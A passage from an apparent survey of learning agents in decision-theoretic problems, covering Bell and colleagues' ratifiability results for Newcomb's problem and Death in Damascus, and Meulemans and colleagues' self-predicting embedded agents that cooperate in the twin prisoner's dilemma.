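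Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning it uses only actions that are best given the policy itself. Here the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner ends up with 5 instead of 10.

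This happens because the policy is a common cause of the action and the prediction. When the learner tries an unusual action, the predictor is still responding to the policy, so the experiment measures the effect of do(A) with the policy held fixed. The learner never finds out what would happen if it changed its policy. A learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box because it has never discovered that taking both would give it 5 more. Bell and colleagues also cite work on learners that assign values directly to policies, which do learn to take one box.

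The result also depends on the predictor. If the predictor forecasts each action with fixed accuracy, the rewards no longer depend separately on the policy. Each time the learner tries taking one box, it probably finds the money there, so an ordinary learner will come to prefer taking one box.

Some problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the learner plays against an opponent with the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

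If the rewards change smoothly with the policy, at least one ratifiable policy exists, which Bell and colleagues prove with Kakutani's theorem. But the learner may not reach one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities you will be in and goes there, so you want to go to the other one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't settle on this policy, so its policy keeps changing.

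Learners that randomise more smoothly do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad than in Damascus, and the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Learners that started out choosing mostly at random, and reduced the randomness slowly enough, reliably found this policy.

Even these learners can fail to reach an equilibrium when one exists, as in the example of the rabbits and wolves. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. When the learner's policy is close to this one, its experience pushes it further away, and they prove that it almost surely never converges. They suspect that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses with the same probabilities as the learner, if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth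 -10. In their simulations, one kind of learner switched between the three actions at longer and longer intervals.

### Agents that predict themselves

Most learners treat their own actions as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent considers many possible universes, each of which includes the agent, and updates their probabilities as it observes what happens and what it does.

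An agent's own action can then be evidence about other agents. If two agents are copies of the same AI model, universes in which they behave alike become more probable, so an agent that considers cooperating will expect its copy to cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues show that this leads to evidential reasoning and to cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

The agent's predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among those it considers. This is difficult because the true universe contains other agents that are predicting this agent. Like Fallenstein and colleagues, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to solve the problem. They prove that their agents converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The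 idea comes partly from Spohn's dependency equilibria.

Both groups use the same kind of oracle to make mutual prediction consistent, yet their agents can behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents evaluate each action as an intervention that leaves the other player's action unchanged, so they defect. Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own action as evidence about the other player's, so two copies can cooperate. Consistent mutual prediction therefore doesn't determine what the agents should do, which also depends on whether they treat their own choice as an intervention or an observation.
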